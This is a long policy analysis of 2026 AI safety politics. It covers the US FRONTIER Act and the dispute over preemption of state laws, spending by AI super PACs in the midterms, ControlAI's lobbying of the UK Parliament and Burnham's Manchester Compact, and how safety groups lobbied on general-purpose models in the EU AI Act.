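The FRONTIER Act rates only "partly" for standards because each developer would still choose the risk thresholds in its framework. Federal regulators would decide which subjects the framework had to cover and could set minimum requirements for each. The strictness of those requirements would depend on the regulators and on how courts interpret the regulators' powers.

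ARI argued that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. This slightly understates the FRONTIER Act, under which verifiers would judge whether those practices are good enough. But the sponsors' summary says that the largest developers must undergo an assessment, and does not make clear whether they must pass it.

ARI also criticized the blueprints that the three leading developers had published. Anthropic's blueprint, which CSIS analyzed, would require a safety framework, but that would meet the groups' demands only if the government also set the standards and an independent auditor checked the results.

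### Whether to accept weaker federal terms

The letter made the groups look more united than they had been. In June, ARI was running advertisements against Trahan's draft while other groups wanted to amend it. In July, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would still override the three state frontier laws. Both then signed the letter, which asked for a floor. They may have praised the act to encourage its sponsors to keep improving it, not because they accepted it as final.

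ARI's position on preemption changed too. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, released shortly before ARI's August blueprint, accepted narrow preemption if Congress first met five other conditions, including binding government standards and independent checks. But the blueprint and the September letter left states free to go further. ARI may have decided that its earlier position conceded too much before negotiations had properly begun.

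The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose its own compliance auditor, provided neither had a financial interest in the other. But Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to assign some audits, because a company that picks its auditor can avoid a strict one.

There is a good argument for accepting something like the FRONTIER Act, which is stronger than SB 53 in several respects. A violation lasting 100 days could cost a developer $100 million, while SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. The Act would also apply to developers in every state and give the federal government emergency powers that no state law provides. If the federal rules worked as intended, overriding the three state laws would remove fairly little existing protection.

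Under the FRONTIER Act, safety groups would lose the chance of stronger state laws later. Illinois required audits just ten months after California passed a law without them, but under the act no state could go further. Safety groups would also depend heavily on the administration in power. The Commerce secretary would appoint the official who wrote the rules, and an administration that disliked regulation could set very weak minimum requirements. State attorneys general could help enforce those requirements but not strengthen them.

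AVERI's proposal to keep state laws in force until the federal rules are ready would solve the timing problem with little burden on companies. It would not help if the federal rules were weak. A bill could address that by letting states regain their powers if the federal government missed its deadlines or failed to enforce the law.

### September 29

The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the parties had not agreed on a bill, so his committee could not take one up until the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress, and he said he was "frustrated by that."

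The same day, Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before their release. Democratic Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. Trump's existing executive order only invited companies to share models up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Early access gives officials time to find a dangerous ability but doesn't by itself let them stop a release.

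Trump and leading AI companies also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, that day. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The biggest developers could be audited under the accord a year before the Illinois requirement begins. But a company could withdraw without breaking the law, the weakness the groups had complained about in their letter two weeks earlier.

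### Why Congress passed nothing

The dispute over state laws explains the Senate's failure to finish a bill before the elections better than the short calendar does, since Congress had already been discussing frontier AI for three years. Republicans and much of the industry wanted a single national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, his cosponsors presented such a standard as a main benefit of the bill. Many Democrats and nearly all the safety groups wanted states to keep their powers. Neither side had the 60 Senate votes to pass its preferred version alone.

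Trump had suggested that he would not sign a bill, which gave senators less reason to make important concessions to pass one. The accord also let Republicans say the government was acting without having to pass a bill. Democrats had some reason to wait because they expected to do well in November.

Safety groups' opposition to preemption contributed to the stalemate but probably did not cause it. The disagreements in the Senate were public before the groups sent their letter, and Democrats had other reasons to protect state laws. The groups helped prevent a weak federal law from replacing stronger state ones. They may also have made it harder to pass a fairly good federal law, which donors and legislators should consider when judging their work.

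### What changes in January

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, so they will chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which should help proposals for government testing, since she has already called for testing at the national laboratories. Cruz will no longer control the committee's schedule, though any senator can still block a bill from passing by unanimous consent.

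A Democrat will chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats had already set up a panel, including Ted Lieu of California, to consider which AI policies to pursue if they won. Committee chairs can call company executives to testify and subpoena documents about safety incidents without the president's approval.

All the pending bills expire when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. By November 19, the date of an outline for a SAFE AI Act, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act's provisions and wanted a federal floor, which would meet the demand that none of the main 2026 bills had met.

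The election improves the Democrats' bargaining position on preemption much more than their chance of passing a strong law. Republican leaders can no longer bring a ban on state AI laws to the floor by themselves. Developers that want one national standard will need Democratic votes, and will probably have to accept stricter rules to get them. Developers will also have more reason to bargain after January 1, when New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect.

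A strong bill will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and to reach two-thirds of both chambers if Trump vetoes it. Democrats could try to attach a smaller measure, such as mandatory testing or more money for CAISI, to a defense or spending bill he wants to sign. A federal floor that states can add to also removes the main thing Republicans and companies would gain from a federal law, which is a single national standard. Obernolte supported the FRONTIER Act partly because it promised that standard, and he may not support a version without it.

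## Election spending by safety groups

The 2026 midterms were the first general election in which AI super PACs spent heavily. Safety advocates began spending because an industry network, Leading the Future, was attacking a legislator who had written an AI safety law, and they feared the attacks would deter other legislators from writing such laws.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Together, they gave nearly all of the $75.5 million that its main committee had raised by March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign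 Finance Tracker*.

The network's founders copied Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who favored strict rules and rewarding friendly ones. This strategy works largely through fear. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against one candidate, Alex Bores. At that price, $100 million would pay for only about 12 such campaigns across 435 House races, but anyone thinking of sponsoring a prominent AI bill would have good reason to expect one.

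Money for a defense might reassure a legislator who is worried about losing an election, whereas better arguments do little. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the safety side's super PAC for this reason. He wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

### Public First and its donors

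Public First is the main safety network. Two former members of Congress lead it: Brad Carson, a Democrat and the president of ARI, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. Its parent organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a bipartisan one called Public First, which mostly passes money to the other two.

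The network looks for candidates who support AI safeguards. Its priorities include more public information about AI companies, export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). These criteria are broad enough to fit both Democrats who favor regulation and Republicans who distrust China.

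Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million of that and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it does not have to name its other donors, and most remain unknown.

This secrecy extends to the super PACs. By the end of September they had raised about $30 million, not counting transfers among themselves, and at least $24 million of it came from Public First Action. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from its other donors. But Anthropic's gifts could have helped the election campaign indirectly by paying for staff and policy advertising that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

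Anthropic's employees face no such restriction when they give their own money. They supplied at least $3.1 million of the $4.9 million that the bipartisan super PAC raised, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei. The company also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

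Public First campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, so its own hidden donors are an embarrassment. Cohen correctly called the arrangement "pretty standard". Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors. In May, the Campaign Legal Center accused two of the group's super PACs of hiding their spending by paying suppliers through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

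### Why the totals differ

Public First puts its own total at over $63 million, but federal filings show only $26.4 million in independent spending by its super PACs. Independent spending goes toward urging people to vote for or against a candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate. Transformer lists $18.5 million for the Democratic committee by December 1 and, in *Defending Our Values PAC*, $7.9 million for the Republican one. The bipartisan committee spent nothing directly.

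The larger number probably includes the nonprofit's issue advertising, spending on state races, and overhead such as salaries and polling. Federal reports of independent spending leave these out. Public First doesn't have to itemize most of them, so outsiders cannot check how it spent the other $37 million.

| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's own total | Over $63 million | Probably everything the network spent |
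| Public First's super PACs | $26.4 million | Independent spending on federal candidates, to December 1 |
| Leading the Future's super PACs | About $35 million | Independent spending of $24.7 million by July, plus about $10 million reported for the general election |
| Industry-aligned super PACs | $27.9 million | Transformer's count of independent spending, to November 6 |
| Safety and populist super PACs | $44.4 million | The same count for the other side |

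The estimate for Leading the Future is higher than Transformer's count for the entire industry side, so one of them must be wrong. Transformer may have missed some late spending. Its tracker showed $3.2 million from the network for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). On either estimate, the two main networks spent similar amounts on federal candidates.

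Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its super PACs had reported only about $76 million by mid-2026, according to Citation Needed, the newsletter that tracks both networks. The rest may have been pledges or money for its nonprofit.

About $18 million of the $44.4 million came from groups outside Public First. Two of them, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, are its allies. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funds You Can Push Back, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are populist groups that mainly attack candidates they see as close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from teachers' unions and tech workers. Together, supporters of regulation outspent the industry on federal candidates, although companies still spend far more on lobbying.

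### The New York primary

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the state's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the June 23 primary was likely to decide who would replace the retiring Jerrold Nadler. Leading the Future started attacking Bores soon after he entered the race. An early advertisement claimed that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

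Public First responded with advertisements supporting Bores. By March, it and Leading the Future had spent $2.55 million, and each had given reporters a poll suggesting its advertisements were working. Only Public First's poll showed Bores in the lead, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Campaigns choose which polls to release, so neither poll was good evidence.

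Spending then rose about ninefold. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $21.3 million from the two networks for or against Bores. Later totals are a little higher, with about $15 million from Public First for him and $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat in the state Assembly.

Leading the Future's target lost, but this probably did not help the network's cause in Congress. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and also campaigned on AI safety. The network's advertisements probably did not decide the race either, and Lasher might well have won if neither AI network had spent anything. Fortune (2026) reports that he was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

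Carson said he "would welcome another fight like Bores" because the race had drawn attention to AI safety. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, called such claims spin, according to a news report on Encode's website. Kovacevich has a point, since Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and lost. The $15 million it spent on the race was more than half of what its super PACs spent on all federal candidates, and nearly six times ARI's total spending in 2024.

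The race may still have reassured other legislators. Before it, a legislator who wrote an AI safety law could expect attacks from Leading the Future and had no reason to count on help. Bores got almost twice as much help as opposition. But legislators could also conclude that writing such a law leads to an expensive, unpleasant campaign that even $15 million may not be enough to win.

### The November results

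Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won in November. The winners included Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat who had campaigned for AI regulation. He beat Representative Gabe Evans, who had complained to the Commerce Department about the RAISE Act. The Democratic committee spent $599,000 against Evans. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a House seat. Gage lists him among Public First's winners, though federal filings show no independent spending on him by its super PACs.

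A record of 10 out of 17 is very weak evidence of whether the money worked. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats that year. Gage names nine candidates in Public First's record, and all four Democrats won while four of the five Republicans lost. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of the nine.

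Both networks can claim the win of Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, which shows another problem with counting wins. Defending Our Values spent about $263,000 supporting him. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, about 50 times as much, so the safety money can hardly have made the difference.

Political committees can also raise their win rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Gage lists three competitive races that its candidates lost, the most expensive of which was Graham's in South Carolina. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future's candidate, the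 Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

The populist groups had the most impressive record, since all ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost. But nearly all of those candidates were Republicans, so the Democratic wave could explain most of the losses. It is harder for the wave to explain Guardrails Alliance's defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, though a single race is weak evidence.

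AI itself probably had only a small effect on how people voted. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue. In an NBC exit poll, however, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible, because people asked about a particular issue often say it matters even if they would not have raised it themselves.

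Much of the concern was about data centers, jobs and electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Some campaigning did address catastrophic risk, such as a Montana campaign advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. A candidate who won by opposing data centers may vote for frontier AI rules, but has not promised to.

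A better test would compare the candidates a network backed with similar candidates from the same party whom the network did not back, and check whether the backed candidates did better than their districts' past results would predict. Even that could mislead, because networks choose candidates partly for their chances of winning. Public First's influence on Congress will be easier to judge from how the winners it backed vote.

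### The objection to Anthropic's money

Critics say safety groups funded by an AI company will serve that company, for example by supporting rules that burden its competitors. They could point to the New York race, where donors tied to OpenAI and Anthropic financed opposite sides. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) includes the view that the fight mirrored the companies' commercial rivalry.

The record of safety groups as a whole does not fit this theory well. They sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic held back until the bill's author had accepted some of its suggestions, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. The other large developers opposed the bill, which also counts against the idea that big AI companies wanted it in order to shut out small ones, though it does not rule out a narrower advantage for Anthropic.

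The differences have grown since then. In 2026 ARI criticized Anthropic's draft federal bill along with those of its competitors, and asked for binding government standards. Other advocates want Anthropic to stop building more powerful models. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that Amodei had proposed slowing down but would not do it alone. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, said Anthropic or OpenAI should stop first, even if others carried on. Groups that want a ban on superintelligence are seeking a law that would prohibit much of what Anthropic is trying to do.

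This is good evidence that Anthropic does not control the safety movement, but most of these critics do not depend on Anthropic's money. Public First does, at least in part, and Anthropic supports its published priorities. The best evidence of Public First's independence is that Carson also leads ARI, which criticized Anthropic's bill in the same year that Public First Action took the company's $40 million. The evidence would be stronger if Public First spent money to elect a candidate who wants a rule Anthropic opposes.

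The risk of dependence will probably grow, because Anthropic can afford to give much more. It reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. Its two gifts together came to less than half a day's revenue.

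## Lobbying the UK Parliament

Labour promised a law on frontier AI in its 2024 election manifesto, more than a year before California enacted SB 53. In early December 2026 Britain still had no such law, and the Labour government had set no date for one. By then more than 125 lawmakers had called for such a law in a signed statement, but lawmakers outside the government have little power to pass laws in Britain.

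The government decides how the House of Commons spends most of its time and normally has a majority there. MPs outside the government can introduce bills, but the Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and opponents can often block a bill by talking until time runs out. A legislator willing to introduce a bill is therefore much less useful to a safety group than one in California. The group has to persuade ministers to adopt its idea or make it awkward for them to refuse.

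### Ways to press ministers

A group usually starts by briefing MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords). The easiest next step for a supporter in either house is to ask a written question, which a minister has to answer. On September 11, 2026, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what the government was discussing with other countries about regulating superintelligence. A Foreign Office minister replied 17 days later, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reply made no new commitments but put the government's position on record, which was that existing regulators handle most AI where people use it and that Britain shares information on risks with its partners.

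In a debate, ministers have to respond in person. One MP used a December 2025 debate to ask for a bill with compulsory safety evaluations and a timeline for introducing it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Members can also join all-party groups, which are informal clubs for people interested in a subject, often run by outside organizations. These groups have no formal powers but are useful for building relationships. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has recruited over 375 parliamentarians to such groups in 40 years, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

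Select committees have more influence. They question ministers and publish cross-party reports, to which the government is expected to reply. A group can submit evidence and suggest recommendations, but the committee's members decide what goes into the report.

Advocacy groups come closest to changing the law directly when an MP proposes an amendment to a government bill, which is much more likely to get debating time than a member's own bill. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with help from ControlAI, proposed adding emergency powers to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems likely to cause severe harm to human life or large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May. In late November the government announced its own amendment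 to the bill, on the unrelated question of whether the new rules should cover government services.

### Charity law and the lobbying register

British charity law has no spending formula like the American one. A charity may campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose, but it cannot exist for a political purpose or support a party. A group created mainly to win a ban on superintelligence would probably not qualify as a charity. ControlAI is a nonprofit company rather than a charity, so these restrictions do not apply to it.

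The UK lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. It excludes in-house lobbyists and all lobbying of ordinary MPs and peers. ControlAI uses its own staff and mostly meets ordinary members, so its campaign does not appear on the register.

Ministers' published meeting lists are more informative. They show at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, more than the 28 held with everyone outside the industry. The analysis comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and many of the meetings may have been about investment rather than regulation. But the gap is large, and access to ministers is especially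 valuable because they control the parliamentary timetable.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI grew out of the AI company Conjecture in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Andrea Miotti founded the group and runs it. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn as one of its backers. Tallinn also funds several American safety groups. Only about three of ControlAI's staff lobbied British parliamentarians in 2025 and early 2026.

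Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with the UK Parliament. ControlAI had no contacts there when it started, so it wrote to lawmakers who had never heard of it and asked to brief them. Two of its staff usually attended each briefing, and at the end ControlAI asked the lawmaker to sign a public statement. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 126 of the first 140 briefings were with lawmakers rather than just their aides.

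MPs and aides who saw the statement early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues.

| Date | Briefings | Lawmakers who had signed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 | Not given |
| December 2025 | Not given | Over 100 |
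| February 2026 | 140, plus some follow-up meetings | Over 100 |
| May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 |
| July 2026 | Not given | Over 125 |

The December figure comes from California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* and the July figure from Fortune (2026). ControlAI gained about seven signatures a month between its first briefings in September 2024 and December 2025, and about five a month from then until May. These rates do not support García Martínez's claim in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The pace may have slowed only because ControlAI was putting more effort into getting existing supporters to act.

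### The conversion rate

ControlAI reports a success rate of 48.5% for its briefings, counting only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, about 78 of the 125 signatures came from briefings and the other 47 came by other routes, such as email. The number from briefings is probably a little lower, since some meetings were follow-ups. Dividing all 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives a rate of 78%, which is much too high because many lawmakers signed without a meeting.

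Persuading nearly half of the people it briefs is a very good result for a group with no contacts, but half of Parliament would not necessarily sign, because lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. By May, only about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed. Another 32 signers sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so could not vote on a bill at Westminster.

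### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The statement asks the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It does not mention a ban, and a Labour MP who signs is asking for what the party's manifesto promised. The statement says that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signers let ControlAI display their names and photographs, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, but do not promise to vote for any bill.

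ControlAI has since asked its supporters to go further than its original statement. It has given the prime minister's office a draft AI bill, and García Martínez writes that its conversations with lawmakers have moved toward prohibiting superintelligence. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that ControlAI published the letter. The most likely signers are the 93 members of the Westminster Parliament who had signed the original statement by May. If all the letter's signers came from that group, about three-quarters of the group were willing to go further, which would be much better evidence of support than the statement itself.

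Sobel introduced the ban on September 8 in a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favor of a new law. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial ...". Its next debate was due on November 13, one of the Fridays for members' own bills. Ten Minute Rule bills rarely pass, and the government had already said it opposed this one, which left it almost no chance.

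Two environmental campaigns suggest how much MPs' signatures can achieve. Zero Hour has won the support of 192 MPs for its climate and nature bill since 2020, about four times as many as ControlAI had in May, but the bill has not become law. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and 18 months after the campaign began, the government announced its own bill, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. Unlike ControlAI, Friends of the Earth had the support of a majority of MPs and a government willing to take up the idea.

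### PauseAI UK and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

PauseAI UK, the British branch of an international volunteer movement, relies more on public pressure. In 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and organized a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety promise. The group also encourages people to write to their MPs.

ControlAI's results suggest that such messages produce few signatures. Its British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and it estimates that these led to between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two briefings per signature. But emails cost a group almost nothing, and they may make an MP more willing to accept a briefing.

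The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, works more quietly, giving officials detailed advice on subjects such as biological threats and AI. In 2024 it urged the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Such advice can reach the people who write policy without making ministers appear to give in to a campaign. It also leaves little public evidence, so the centre's influence is even harder to judge than ControlAI's. Burnham now wants developers to report incidents quickly, but ministers could just as easily have taken that idea from California or New York.

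### The bill that has not arrived

Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would seek appropriate legislation but did not list an AI bill. None had appeared by the time Keir Starmer left office in the summer of 2026.

Pressure increased that September, after AI agents attacked government systems abroad and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On September 14 Parliament's human rights committee called for a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Two months later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went into much more detail in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British rules. The government's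 AI Security Institute has no legal right to test a model before release, developers have no general duty to report incidents, and ministers lack the power to stop a dangerous model from being deployed.

Ministers were not persuaded. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centers and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a technology lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their material without a license, but that is not a ban on training models. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

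The government was less dismissive in a September letter to the business committee, in which Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But its formal reply to the human rights committee on November 20 again emphasized the role of existing regulators.

### The Manchester Compact

Ten days later, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control of it. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree on at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles:

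- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He also said some safeguards might have to start before the summit. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

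A reasonable argument for this order is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so a British law would have limited reach over how they train them. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and the United States is a member. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Even a successful summit would probably produce principles that each country would then have to write into law. Britain could meanwhile require developers to let the AI Security Institute test any model they offer to British customers. The business committee wants both domestic laws and an international convention.

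### How much credit the campaigners deserve

In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says he was influenced by the AI Security Institute, other national leaders and conversations with AI companies, some of which told him that "intervention is needed". He does not mention any campaign group. The institute had written to him the day before, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

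In a letter published on September 11, ControlAI asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and by September 22 he had said he would. The timing suggests that the letter influenced him, but this is weak evidence because Coxon's resignation and the hacking incidents came at about the same time and gave any prime minister a reason to act. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, when Starmer was still prime minister.

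The campaigners' influence on the committees is also hard to trace. Sir Desmond Swayne had signed ControlAI's statement, but he was only one member of the human rights committee, whose interest in AI was much broader.

Britain has no frontier AI law for safety groups to take credit for, and the compact doesn't ban superintelligence. Their best claim is that they made superintelligence a respectable subject in Parliament. Few British lawmakers had discussed it before ControlAI's campaign, and the group's supporters in Parliament have since raised it in two Lords debates, an amendment and a bill. If ministers do introduce an AI bill, these members can propose stronger rules, which will be harder to ignore if the government's majority is small or the Lords supports the changes.

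## Lobbying the European Union

The EU, unlike Britain, already has a law on frontier AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. The Commission's first draft contained no such rules. Safety groups asked for them early and had some success before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject.

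### Where an outside group can act

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws, so the earliest chance to influence a law is before the Commission drafts it. The Future of Life Institute published its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

The draft then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments sit. A few lead members write most of Parliament's position, so a group can achieve a lot by persuading them and their advisers. In the Council, the country holding the six-month presidency writes the compromise texts, but every government has a say, so groups also lobby national governments. The Future of Life Institute's entry in the German Bundestag's lobbying register (2026) lists EU legislation among the institute's interests and describes direct meetings with politicians.

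Parliament and the Council settle their differences in closed three-way talks with the Commission, called trilogues. The secrecy favors lobbyists with good contacts. In October 2023, Microsoft sent governments a paper responding to a new compromise that the press did not report until four days later, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

After a law passes, guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards determine what its general duties mean. In 2025 the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the Commission, asked experts worldwide how to estimate training compute and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it, according to *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*. Contributing to standards takes more work. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that members have to spend hours on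 them every week, time that most nonprofits cannot spare.

### The groups and what they declare

| Group | Base | Main work on EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | United States, with a Brussels office since 2021 | Getting general-purpose models into the AI Act |
| The Future Society | United States, with staff working on the EU | Tiers of rules based on training compute; the code of practice |
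| SaferAI | Paris | Risk management standards; the code of practice |
| French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) | Paris | The code of practice; international limits on dangerous AI |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland, with a Brussels office | General-purpose model rules; the code of practice |
| International Center for Future Generations, now the Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | Forecasting AI progress; oversight of computing power |

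Organizations that lobby the EU declare their aims, staff and funding in its Transparency Register. Since September 2021, noncommercial groups have had to declare only their total budget, not what they spend on lobbying, so nobody can calculate from the register how much the safety groups spend on lobbying.

These lobbying operations can be small. The Future Society had a total budget of €1.99 million in 2023 and four people working part-time on EU policy, the equivalent of two full-time staff, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Five donors supplied €1.92 million of its funding, including €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute, so the two groups are not entirely independent. It has six meetings with senior Commission officials on record (one appears twice), three of them in October and November 2023, when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were most at risk.

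### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use. It set strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example, but almost none for spam filters. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer could escape the rules entirely.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, proposed to state explicitly that selling a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger" any obligations, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

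The Future of Life Institute argued against this proposal largely on the grounds that it was unfair to small businesses. Under Slovenia's text, a ten-person company that built a hiring tool on an American model would have had to prove that the tool was accurate and safe, although it could not inspect the model. The American developer, which could inspect it, would have had no obligations. If the law covered the developer instead, one set of checks could serve hundreds of customers.

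In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed three new articles, 4a to 4c, that would require developers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and have an outside body check them before sale. On May 13 France, which held the presidency after Slovenia, replaced Slovenia's exclusion of general-purpose systems with its own Articles 4a to 4c. These covered general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses but imposed only some of the Act's duties, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

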